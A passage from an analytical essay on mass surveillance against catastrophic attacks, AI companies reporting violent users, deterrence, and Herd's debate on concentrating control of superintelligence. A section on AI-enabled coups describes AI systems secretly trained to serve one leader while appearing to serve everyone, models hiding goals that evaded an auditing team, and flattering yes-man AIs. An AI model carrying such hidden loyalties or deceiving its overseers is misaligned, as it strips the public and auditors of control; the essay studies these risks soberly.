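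He suggests that a careful system built in calm times might still reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one from being built in a panic. That is possible, but a panicking government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Nielsen thinks the scheme is best considered only if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close.

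### Rare plotters and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting mass murder, and a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about eight million innocent people, so only about one alarm in 8,000 will be real.

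Follow-up checks can help a lot. The table shows the results if everyone flagged goes through a second check and then a third, each as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 990 | 8 million |
| After the second check | 980 | 8,000 |
| After the third check | 970 | 8 |

The checks are unlikely to be independent, though. A thriller writer or a vaccine researcher may look suspicious to different AIs for the same reasons. If one in 1,000 of the people wrongly flagged would fail every similar test, 8,000 innocent people would remain on the list however many times the authorities repeated the test. A useful follow-up needs different evidence, such as the person's purchases or an interviewer's assessment.

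The number of reviewers needed depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. Reviewing eight million false alarms a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 740 full-time staff. Reviewing eight million a day would take about 270,000.

What happens to people between checks also matters. Bostrom mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. After the first check, a flagged person's chance of being a plotter is about 0.01 per cent, far below that threshold. After the second it is 11 per cent, so the government would jail 8,000 innocent people along with 980 plotters. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing even a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

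Each check also clears some plotters. By the end, 30 of the 1,000 have escaped, so the authorities intercept 97 per cent, short of the 99 per cent required for ten million capable people in the earlier table. They could catch more plotters by clearing fewer people at each check, but they would then have to investigate more innocent people.

### When AI companies call the police

AI companies already face this trade-off on a smaller scale, because some people tell chatbots that they want to kill someone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag worrying conversations and trained staff read them in context. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

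The best-known failure of these checks preceded a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The suspect had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

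According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI has said that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Seven families have sued the company and Altman for negligence, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026).

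The automated detector worked in this case, and the mistake came later, when people had to decide how much evidence was enough. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. Reporting it seems right in hindsight, but it is hard to say how unreasonable the old threshold was without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

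A case in Florida went better. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The automated system flagged the conversations, OpenAI staff reviewed them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Local detectives compared the logs with text messages he had sent the woman and concluded that the threat was credible. 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a repost of the same article, dates his arrest to 29 May 2026, about six days after the FBI passed on the records.

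He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. The text messages were a good second check because they came from outside the chatbot. Detectives might not have been able to tell from the chatbot conversations alone whether he was planning a murder or only fantasising about one.

Other companies report users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

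OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If it had 500 million users, that would be about one referral for every 2.5 million users. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them would produce 500,000 false alarms, so a process like OpenAI's has to filter out nearly all flags before referring cases to the police. The company hasn't said how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. It plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

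Governments also ask AI companies for users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI is adding measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, which might help if, as Amodei suggests, killers copy each other.

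#### What the law requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency, but 虎嗅网 notes that it sets no specific safety standards for them. The article compares the companies to psychotherapists after Tarasoff, the 1976 ruling by California's highest court that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. Critics of that ruling feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists. Chatbot users could likewise start hiding their plans, and then nobody would have a chance to talk them out of it.

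Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and some of these laws take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists their common themes as telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, having procedures for crises, and not passing chatbots off as licensed professionals. Reporting dangerous users to the police isn't among those themes.

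Canada may go further with Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more* (2026) reports that the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis procedures for cases involving violence. It would also create a Digital Safety Commission, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). One AI safety advocate called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

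All these measures cover people who use a company's chatbot. They mostly catch people who are careless or who perhaps half want someone to stop them. A patient plotter can run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company sees the conversation. Bostrom's freedom tag would capture his screen, but only by capturing everyone's, which is what makes the tag so alarming.

### The attacker's dilemma

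Surveillance can also prevent attacks by making people think they will be caught. After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel in 1984, it told her "we have only to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always. PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* summarises a 2026 essay by Naci Cankaya, who works on monitoring AI hardware. He thinks defenders can sometimes reverse this advantage. An attacker has to stay hidden from the first preparations to the end, while defenders may need to notice him only once.

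A rational attacker is better off doing nothing if

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose a theft would bring in $1 million, and the punishment would be as bad for the thief as losing $4 million. If he keeps the money even when caught, the theft stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. If the police also take the money back, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Defenders can therefore deter attacks by improving detection, increasing the penalty or stopping attackers before they benefit.

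Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied how people can compute something together when some of them may cheat. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, or that they may break any rule. Aumann and Lindell added the "covert adversary", who cheats only if he is unlikely to get caught. Their protocols have a deterrence factor, *ε*, which is the minimum probability that the others detect an attempt to cheat. If *ε* is one half, cheats get caught at least half the time, which is enough to deter anyone who would lose more than twice what he stood to gain.

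It is even better if bigger attacks are easier to notice. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away by talking, making a mistake or having second thoughts. A lone plotter then has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of exposure. AI may weaken this protection by letting one person use software in place of 19 accomplices who might have given the plot away. A company that monitors the software could restore some of that protection.

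To deter attacks, a defender needs to detect them and have some idea who carried them out. Bueno de Mesquita, Wolitzky and a colleague (2018) modelled a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only imperfect evidence of which one struck. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, presumably because the defender is more likely to blame the first. Improving only detection or only identification can increase attacks, but improving both together reduces them. So an alarm that reveals a cyberattack may do little good without better evidence of where the attack came from.

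Deterrence doesn't work on people with nothing to lose, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo. If the penalty is zero, no chance of detection can satisfy the inequality. The man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill himself after killing his former girlfriend, so the threat of prison would probably not have stopped him, but the police could still stop him by arriving first. Detection helps against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual only if it comes early enough for somebody to intervene.

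One commenter on Cankaya's essay doubts that deterrence would work on people with superintelligence either. They might invent a weapon that leaves nobody able to retaliate, and they might build it underground or in space, where rivals can't look. This is speculative, but deterrence depends on somebody surviving to punish the attacker.

### Watching without ruling

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks and still leave people as free as they are now, or freer. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees against abuse, including mathematical proofs where possible. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to have done relatively little harm with that knowledge. This is mildly encouraging, but the Stasi's files did so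 much damage because of what the state could do with them, and Apple can't arrest anyone, has competitors and has to obey the courts.

Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no competition, and no division of the work among people with different motives. Nielsen finds this hopeful, because designers could improve such systems a lot with fairly obvious changes.

An AI inspector could read all of a laboratory's records, answer one question, such as whether anyone there is making a banned pathogen, and then erase what it has read. A human inspector can't choose to forget a trade secret or an embarrassing email. But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. The world has fewer than 2³³ people, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to identify any one of them. The system would therefore need to limit how many questions officials can ask as well as what each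 answer reveals. It would also need a way to check that the AI answering is the one the public agreed to.

**Encrypted records with a public log.** The cameras or laboratory machines could encrypt their records, and several organisations could each hold part of the key. Bostrom discusses a similar system, which needs permission from independent parties to operate and shows officials only the information they need. Every search could be recorded in a public log, where each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Anyone with a copy of the latest fingerprint could then tell if an official had altered an old entry. The log would reveal abuse only afterwards, and would help only if courts or voters could still punish it.

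**Several independent watchers.** Suppose three organisations each recognise 90 per cent of real plots, wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent people, and make their mistakes independently. If all three have to agree before the police act, they catch 73 per cent of plots. If any two are enough, they catch 97 per cent and wrongly flag only 0.03 per cent of innocent people, which is better on both counts than one organisation alone. In one of Bostrom's variations, the system sends anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities learn who is in it only if at least ten think it needs investigating. This would make it harder for officials to pursue a personal enemy, but it wouldn't protect someone whom much of the public dislikes.

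**Watching materials and machines.** Authorities might be able to watch a few dangerous supplies instead of everybody. Suppose a weapon requires a machine that only 100,000 people buy, and 100 of them are plotters. The detector from the earlier example would flag 99 plotters and about 100 innocent people. About half of its alarms would be real, compared with one in 8,000 when it watched everyone. The authorities also wouldn't need to know what anyone says at home.

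DNA orders and large collections of AI chips are natural places to start monitoring. Bostrom suggests tracking key materials, checking customers and protecting whistleblowers before trying anything more drastic. Like chip controls, these measures would no longer be enough once a dangerous AI model could run on a home computer.

### Who would run it?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that factories and computers will become smaller and more efficient, and that people will put them in more places, including underground and in orbit. If many people had AI able to invent new weapons, preventing disaster would require detailed monitoring of nearly all computing and manufacturing. Whoever ran that monitoring would hold supreme power, which would defeat the purpose of giving powerful AI to everyone.

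This is a strong objection to a single worldwide system with secret rules and its own police. It is weaker against a company that screens DNA orders, because refusing to sell DNA doesn't give the company control of a country. The objection's strength depends on how much the watchers can see, what they can do about it, and who can overrule them.

Herd himself suggests a possible solution, though not a finished design. Several parties could use encryption to share control of the monitoring, and special AIs, whose workings anyone could verify, could answer security questions while keeping everything else private. He thinks existing proposals for keeping widely shared power stable are badly lacking.

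Even if the encryption worked perfectly, people would have to agree on which questions count as security questions. A government might want to include "Is anyone planning to overthrow us?", and its opponents would have good reason to refuse. Requiring rival countries to approve each new question would help, but it would risk deadlock.

Somebody also has to act on what the surveillance finds. If a network of watchers discovered a group building a weapon in a basement, it would still have to send people or machines strong enough to stop them. If the group had very powerful AI, the enforcers would need something stronger. Herd argues that a leader with AI strong enough to prevent everyone else's attacks could probably use it to attack them too. Encryption can't by itself prevent such attacks, because it only limits what the enforcers know.

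## Would the world be safer if few people controlled the strongest AI?

Stopping a group that has very powerful AI may take something even more powerful, so somebody would need a large lead over everyone else. Most people find that frightening, but in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that it may be the least bad option, and that the fewer people who control superintelligence at first, the better.

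He limits this claim to AI that can invent new kinds of weapon or quickly build better AI. He would like everyone to have AI up to that point, and he thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer. He would also prefer a slowdown or a pause to a world run by one person. If he weren't worried about AI that pursues its own goals, he would be undecided about whether few or many people should control the strongest AI. But each extra group that builds superintelligence might build one that pursues its own goals.

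### Herd's case for few hands

A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, so a million rifle owners can keep each other in check. Herd compares AI that can improve itself to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Whoever first tells it to improve itself could overtake the others before they react, and everyone knows that someone else might do it first. A ruthless person is more likely to go first, because people with scruples would hesitate. So spreading this sort of AI widely could still produce a single ruler, and probably a worse one than if few people had controlled it.

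Herd's more surprising claim about power is that most of the suffering under past rulers came from fear, greed and ignorance. Most monarchs who lost power risked death or torture, along with their families. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A regional party chief in the Soviet Union told Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production was crippled for years. In Herd's view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anybody's land or labour, and accurate advice.

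Herd concludes that competing for power corrupts people, but "secure power probably purifies". He means that decades or centuries of safe reflection would make a ruler's values more consistent. This would be good if the ruler wished other people more good than harm, and terrible if the ruler was a sadist. Herd thinks nearly everyone wishes others more good than harm.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent. He expects the ruler to be whoever is US president at the time, and suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 election.

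These figures are guesses, as Herd more or less says. He writes that psychology supports his view "albeit indirectly" and that he has found almost no other close analysis of the question. He also admits that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, came from asking two AI models.

Even if he is right, a 10 per cent chance of permanent horror is enormous. It could still be lower than the risk from spreading such AI widely, because people would gamble on a ruler only once, whereas attackers would get new chances every year. But this depends on the first ruler staying in power. If a new ruler took over every 30 years, each with a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, the chance of at least one horrible one in 300 years would be about 40 per cent.

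### Would a few altruists be enough?

Another argument for concentration is that if AI makes the world rich enough, looking after everyone will cost AI's owners almost nothing. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person per year. If AI multiplied it a thousandfold, 1 per cent of the total would give everyone about $140,000 a year. Most of the people in charge wouldn't have to be good, as long as a few cared enough to pay for this.

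The altruists could arguably stop ruthless colleagues from pushing them aside and taking their share, because weapons nobody can defend against would protect the altruists too. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but doesn't attack it, because North Korea could do unacceptable damage in return. An altruist with a similar weapon could threaten to use it if the others tried to get rid of everyone else.

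This argument supports rule by a few people but not by one, because a sole ruler has no altruistic colleagues. If any member of the group can threaten the rest for the sake of the poor, any member can also threaten them for worse reasons, so the group faces a smaller version of the problem it was supposed to solve. An altruist might also be unwilling to carry out a threat that would kill the people she wanted to protect.

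Even if giving a few people control of the strongest AI worked, everyone else would depend on what those few chose to give them and could not demand it. Most would probably prefer that to dying in a plague, but it isn't the same as having rights.

### The case against

Herd developed his essay during a written debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, still disagreed at the end, and published the debate as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or …*.

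According to cousin_it, Leopold's rule shows that how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on their power over them. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, though his character was the same. Belgium had a parliament and a constitution, while he ruled the Congo as his private property.

Herd would say that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to force anyone to collect. But cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and that didn't protect them. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land. That is true, but a ruler with plenty of everything might still want something that other people stood in the way of. He could prefer creatures of his own design to existing human beings. Or he could sincerely believe in a religion or ideology and force it on everyone for their own good,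 like the idealists whom Baumeister blames for the worst killing of the twentieth century.

They also disagree about whether a ruler's AI would tell him the truth. Herd expects a superintelligence to be truthful with its owner unless he asks it not to be, and thinks a ruler would remember having asked for flattery. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI too. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. A ruler whose AI agreed with everything he said might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

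A reader of Herd's essay attacked its view of human nature and said his theory amounted to "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Herd had argued that Russian nobles mostly mistreated their serfs for money or sex, and seldom out of sadism. The reader replied that hurting people for a small gain is exactly what evil is. Nearly everyone has sexual desires and chances to steal, the reader argued, and good people don't act on them at someone else's expense. So Herd had only shown that the nobles were evil in the ordinary way.

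Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything, and that most people, including most powerful ones, have more empathy than sadism. He is predicting how people would behave once profit no longer tempted them, while the reader is judging them by how they behaved when it did. Both could be right, but Herd's prediction holds only if the temptations disappear, and some of them can't. Only one person can be first, however much AI produces, and a ruler might enjoy admiration, obedience or winning an old argument however rich he was.

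A commenter on the debate similarly argued that a dictator might want to control everyone's opinions, since plenty of people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this, but thinks the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want. He adds that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". Many people would regard that as one of the worst things a ruler could do, because nobody could then object to anything else the ruler did.

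Another commenter doubts that comfort improves people at all. A three-year-old who got whatever he asked for and never faced a difficulty unless he requested one probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself. Adults start with more sense, but they also often change because something in their lives has gone wrong. A ruler with a superintelligence could always find a distraction instead of changing.

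### What experiments show about power

In Herd's theory, insecurity makes powerful people worse and security makes them better. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which most leaders served their group. But when leaders might lose their position, those who were keen to dominate others put their own power first. They withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member, and denied a capable one any influence. They stopped doing this when their group was competing against another.

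In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) found something similar in workplaces. In one of their studies, 159 Dutch supervisors rated how much they feared losing power, and a subordinate of each rated how selfishly the supervisor behaved. The more fearful supervisors were rated as more selfish, especially in competitive workplaces. This could partly be because selfish supervisors have more reason to fear for their jobs. But when the researchers varied the fear of losing power in an imaginary scenario, greater fear also made people say they would act more selfishly.

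The second claim has much weaker support. In another set of four studies, powerful people behaved less ethically than powerless people only when their power was stable. The difference seemed to come from their attitude to risk, which fits the idea that people who might lose their position are more careful. This is consistent with the other findings, because fear of losing power can make a leader sabotage rivals but also hesitate to cheat. Superintelligence would remove both effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

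In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed leaders who had complete control over how much real money they and their followers were paid. Leaders could take more for themselves, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240 people, participants first said what a responsible leader ought to do, and leaders knew the answer. Honest people behaved better than others at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

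This is fairly direct evidence against Herd, since the followers could not overrule the leader. But it covers people who wanted more money, over a short period. Herd can reasonably say that someone who already had everything for a hundred years might behave differently.

Many other studies of power deserve less trust. Some asked people to stand in a confident posture. Data Colada, a blog that checks psychological research, examined 33 studies cited in support of this "power posing" and found no sign of a real effect in their results. Other studies asked people to remember a time when they had power. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* found that the effects of this exercise shrink or even reverse when the memory is hard to recall. Both methods resemble social priming, in which a small cue is supposed to change how people behave. In one collection of 52 attempts by independent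 teams to repeat priming experiments, none clearly reproduced the original result.

Larger studies have weakened some specific claims too. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments with 1,305 people and concludes that power doesn't stop people from sharing information with their group. In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) made four attempts to replicate a well-known study that had linked high social class to unethical behaviour, and found the link in only one. Reviews such as *On power and its corrupting effects* list many findings that power makes people selfish and entitled, but the average effect may be smaller than those findings suggest.

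#### Who gets power

Powerful people may behave badly partly because of who they were before they gained power. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) used five studies with 1,366 people to separate this explanation from the effect of power itself. In one, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work. The researchers had programmed the rolls to add up to 12, so the 63 people who claimed 14 or more were lying.

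People with powerful jobs lied more often, and they also had slightly more dominant personalities, meaning they were more forceful and more willing to coerce others. Once the researchers accounted for dominance, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant. In other studies, they gave people power at random, and its effects were inconsistent.

This both supports and weakens Herd's case. It suggests that power itself may do less damage than people think, but also that those who reach the top are not representative of humanity. Herd accepts that malevolent people are more common among the powerful, though he thinks less than 1 per cent of all people are plainly sadistic. If the true figure were 0.5 per cent, and such people were ten times as common among likely rulers, the chance of getting one would be 5 per cent. That is the middle of his range, and it excludes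 anyone who does terrible things for other reasons. A violent struggle for control of superintelligence would presumably make such a ruler more likely.

#### Rulers who felt secure

History can't settle the question, because no ruler has been as secure as Herd imagines. But Leopold came fairly close in the Congo. He never went there, and no Congolese could threaten his life, yet his safety didn't make him kinder. He gave up the colony in 1908 because of a campaign abroad, but someone who ruled the whole world would face no pressure from other countries.

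Other cases weaken Herd's hope that good information would prevent disasters. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong that the Great Leap Forward was going badly. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued for about two more years. Herd could reply that Mao saw Peng as a rival and might have listened to an AI, but a ruler who has staked his reputation on a policy has reasons to reject criticism from any source.

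In the debate, cousin_it also says that millions starved in India under British rule, but that such famines ended with independence. This is broadly right, but independence can't be the whole explanation, since China was independent when millions starved there. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press, which give a government a reason to prevent famine. Sen's explanation is a better argument against Herd, because Herd's ruler would face neither elections nor a free press.

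### Ruling without other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would remove this check, so that a tiny group or even one person could seize a country, including an established democracy. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computing power for 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion skilled workers.

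They describe three routes to a coup:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody might settle beforehand what they should do if an order is illegal. A war or other emergency would make it easier to rush this through.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation would pass this on to the next, until some of them were running the army's weapons.
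- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's machines. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Secret loyalty is plausible, since researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These hidden goals are still crude and fairly easy to find with the right access. But in one test, a team that could only talk to a model, without seeing its inner workings or training data, failed to discover its hidden objective.

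Amodei thinks the misuse of AI to seize or hold power is probably more worrying than its misuse by lone attackers. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. An AI that could read everyone's messages could list the people who disagree with the government before they organised. He also fears that chatbots that gather information about people over years could brainwash many of them into supporting whoever controls the chatbots.

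He thinks a balance between several great powers wouldn't solve this. Each might be unable to conquer the others but still repress its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a problem for Herd's opponents too, because power can be widely spread among governments without ordinary people having any of it.

Davidson and colleagues think preparation could make the risk of coups very low. They want AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They also want independent auditors to see a model's training data and inner workings, and AI companies to have security that holds against the chief executive as well as foreign spies. They say armies should buy AI from several suppliers, though this gives little protection if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to build their products. They also say no single person should command enough machines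 to stage a coup.

A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and his colleagues reply that other powerful people would resist, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if it were easy. The second point seems right, and it also applies to Herd's proposal, because someone who would never have plotted a coup might find it hard to refuse control of the world if it were offered.

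### Between one ruler and everyone

Few people want either one ruler or everyone to control the strongest AI, and there are several possible arrangements in between. In the debate, both Herd and cousin_it say they would rather not build superintelligence, or would build one that acts on good values instead of obeying somebody. They disagree only about what to do if neither is possible.

Amodei favours a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, which could use the strongest AI to defend themselves and limit what autocracies do with theirs. He would forbid members to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and would like the worst abuses to count as crimes against humanity. If a member turns on its citizens, the other governments can object, but their objections may not matter much if one member owns most of the computers. Countries outside the coalition would also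 have reason to fear it, and Jervis's security dilemma suggests that they would race to catch up or strike first.

Herd thinks competition is what makes leaders dangerous, so his reasoning counts against any arrangement in which rivals hold separate AIs. The only such arrangement he finds fairly plausible is the United States and China developing AI side by side, each deterred by the other's nuclear weapons. The two could instead agree to keep such AI from everyone else, much as the Americans and Soviets both tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That might keep it away from terrorists, but it would leave everyone else at the mercy of two governments.

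A single joint project would avoid the race, but Davidson and colleagues advise against putting all advanced AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the skill to check its work, and the army and the government depend on one supplier. If governments do set up a single project, they should design it from the start so that its leaders can't use it to take over.

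Herd prefers a small group to one person. If the AI acted on something like the average of the members' wishes, one sadist among them would do much less harm. He adds that it would be "much better" if the public directed the group through elections or something similar, which brings him a lot closer to his critics. But the AI would have to ignore any member who tried to cut out the others, and the members would have to agree to that before any of them was strong enough to try.

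AI companies already let most people use the best AI, which refuses to help them make weapons. One commenter on the debate would build on this by making it much harder for anyone, including the company and the head of state, to take control of the AI, and by letting the public choose the restrictions more democratically. People could then have a superhuman doctor without having a superhuman weapons designer. This seems the most attractive of these arrangements, though somebody would still have to enforce the rules and stop other groups from building AI without these restrictions.

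### What the disagreement depends on

Herd and cousin_it disagree most plainly about weapons. Herd thinks that if many people hold the strongest AI, safety requires a defence against every weapon AI could invent, and he wouldn't bet on that. But cousin_it calls the ability to threaten the whole world "a moving target", because everyone else's technology improves too. He argues that if someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find a cure. He admits that an unstoppable basement weapon is possible, but thinks the danger from overlords is much more certain.

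His example is weak, because finding a cure is much quicker than getting it to billions of people. He also relies on police drones to shoot down assassins' drones and on the NSA's AI to stop hackers. So his proposal still leaves some people with more power than others, and he has to explain what would stop the owners of the bigger AIs from misusing them. He answers that smaller AIs would let people resist on a small scale. Herd doubts that this would do more than annoy a ruler who doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

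The risk from spreading power depends heavily on defence. In the earlier example of ten million capable people, the risk of at least one successful attack over a century was 63 per cent with no defences, far above Herd's 1 to 10 per cent for a horrible ruler. With defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts, it was about 1 per cent, the bottom of his range. The comparison is rough because all the figures are guesses and it leaves out severity. An attack that kills thousands is much less bad than a permanent tyranny, which strengthens the case for spreading power wherever defences work.

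The speed of progress matters because rivals can restrain each other only while they are roughly equal. Davidson thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after it takes over AI research. That is nine times the recent pace, so a competitor three months behind would be behind by more than two years of progress at recent rates. If progress is that fast, one group may pull ahead whatever anyone prefers, and safeguards against coups would have to be in place before it did. If progress is slower, rivals have more time to catch up and governments have more time to notice an abuse, and there is much less reason to accept a single ruler.

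The remaining disagreement, about how absolute power would change a person, is the hardest to settle in advance. Experiments last for hours and give people power over a few strangers' money. The only full test would be to give someone absolute power and wait, and nobody could end that test if Herd turned out to be wrong.
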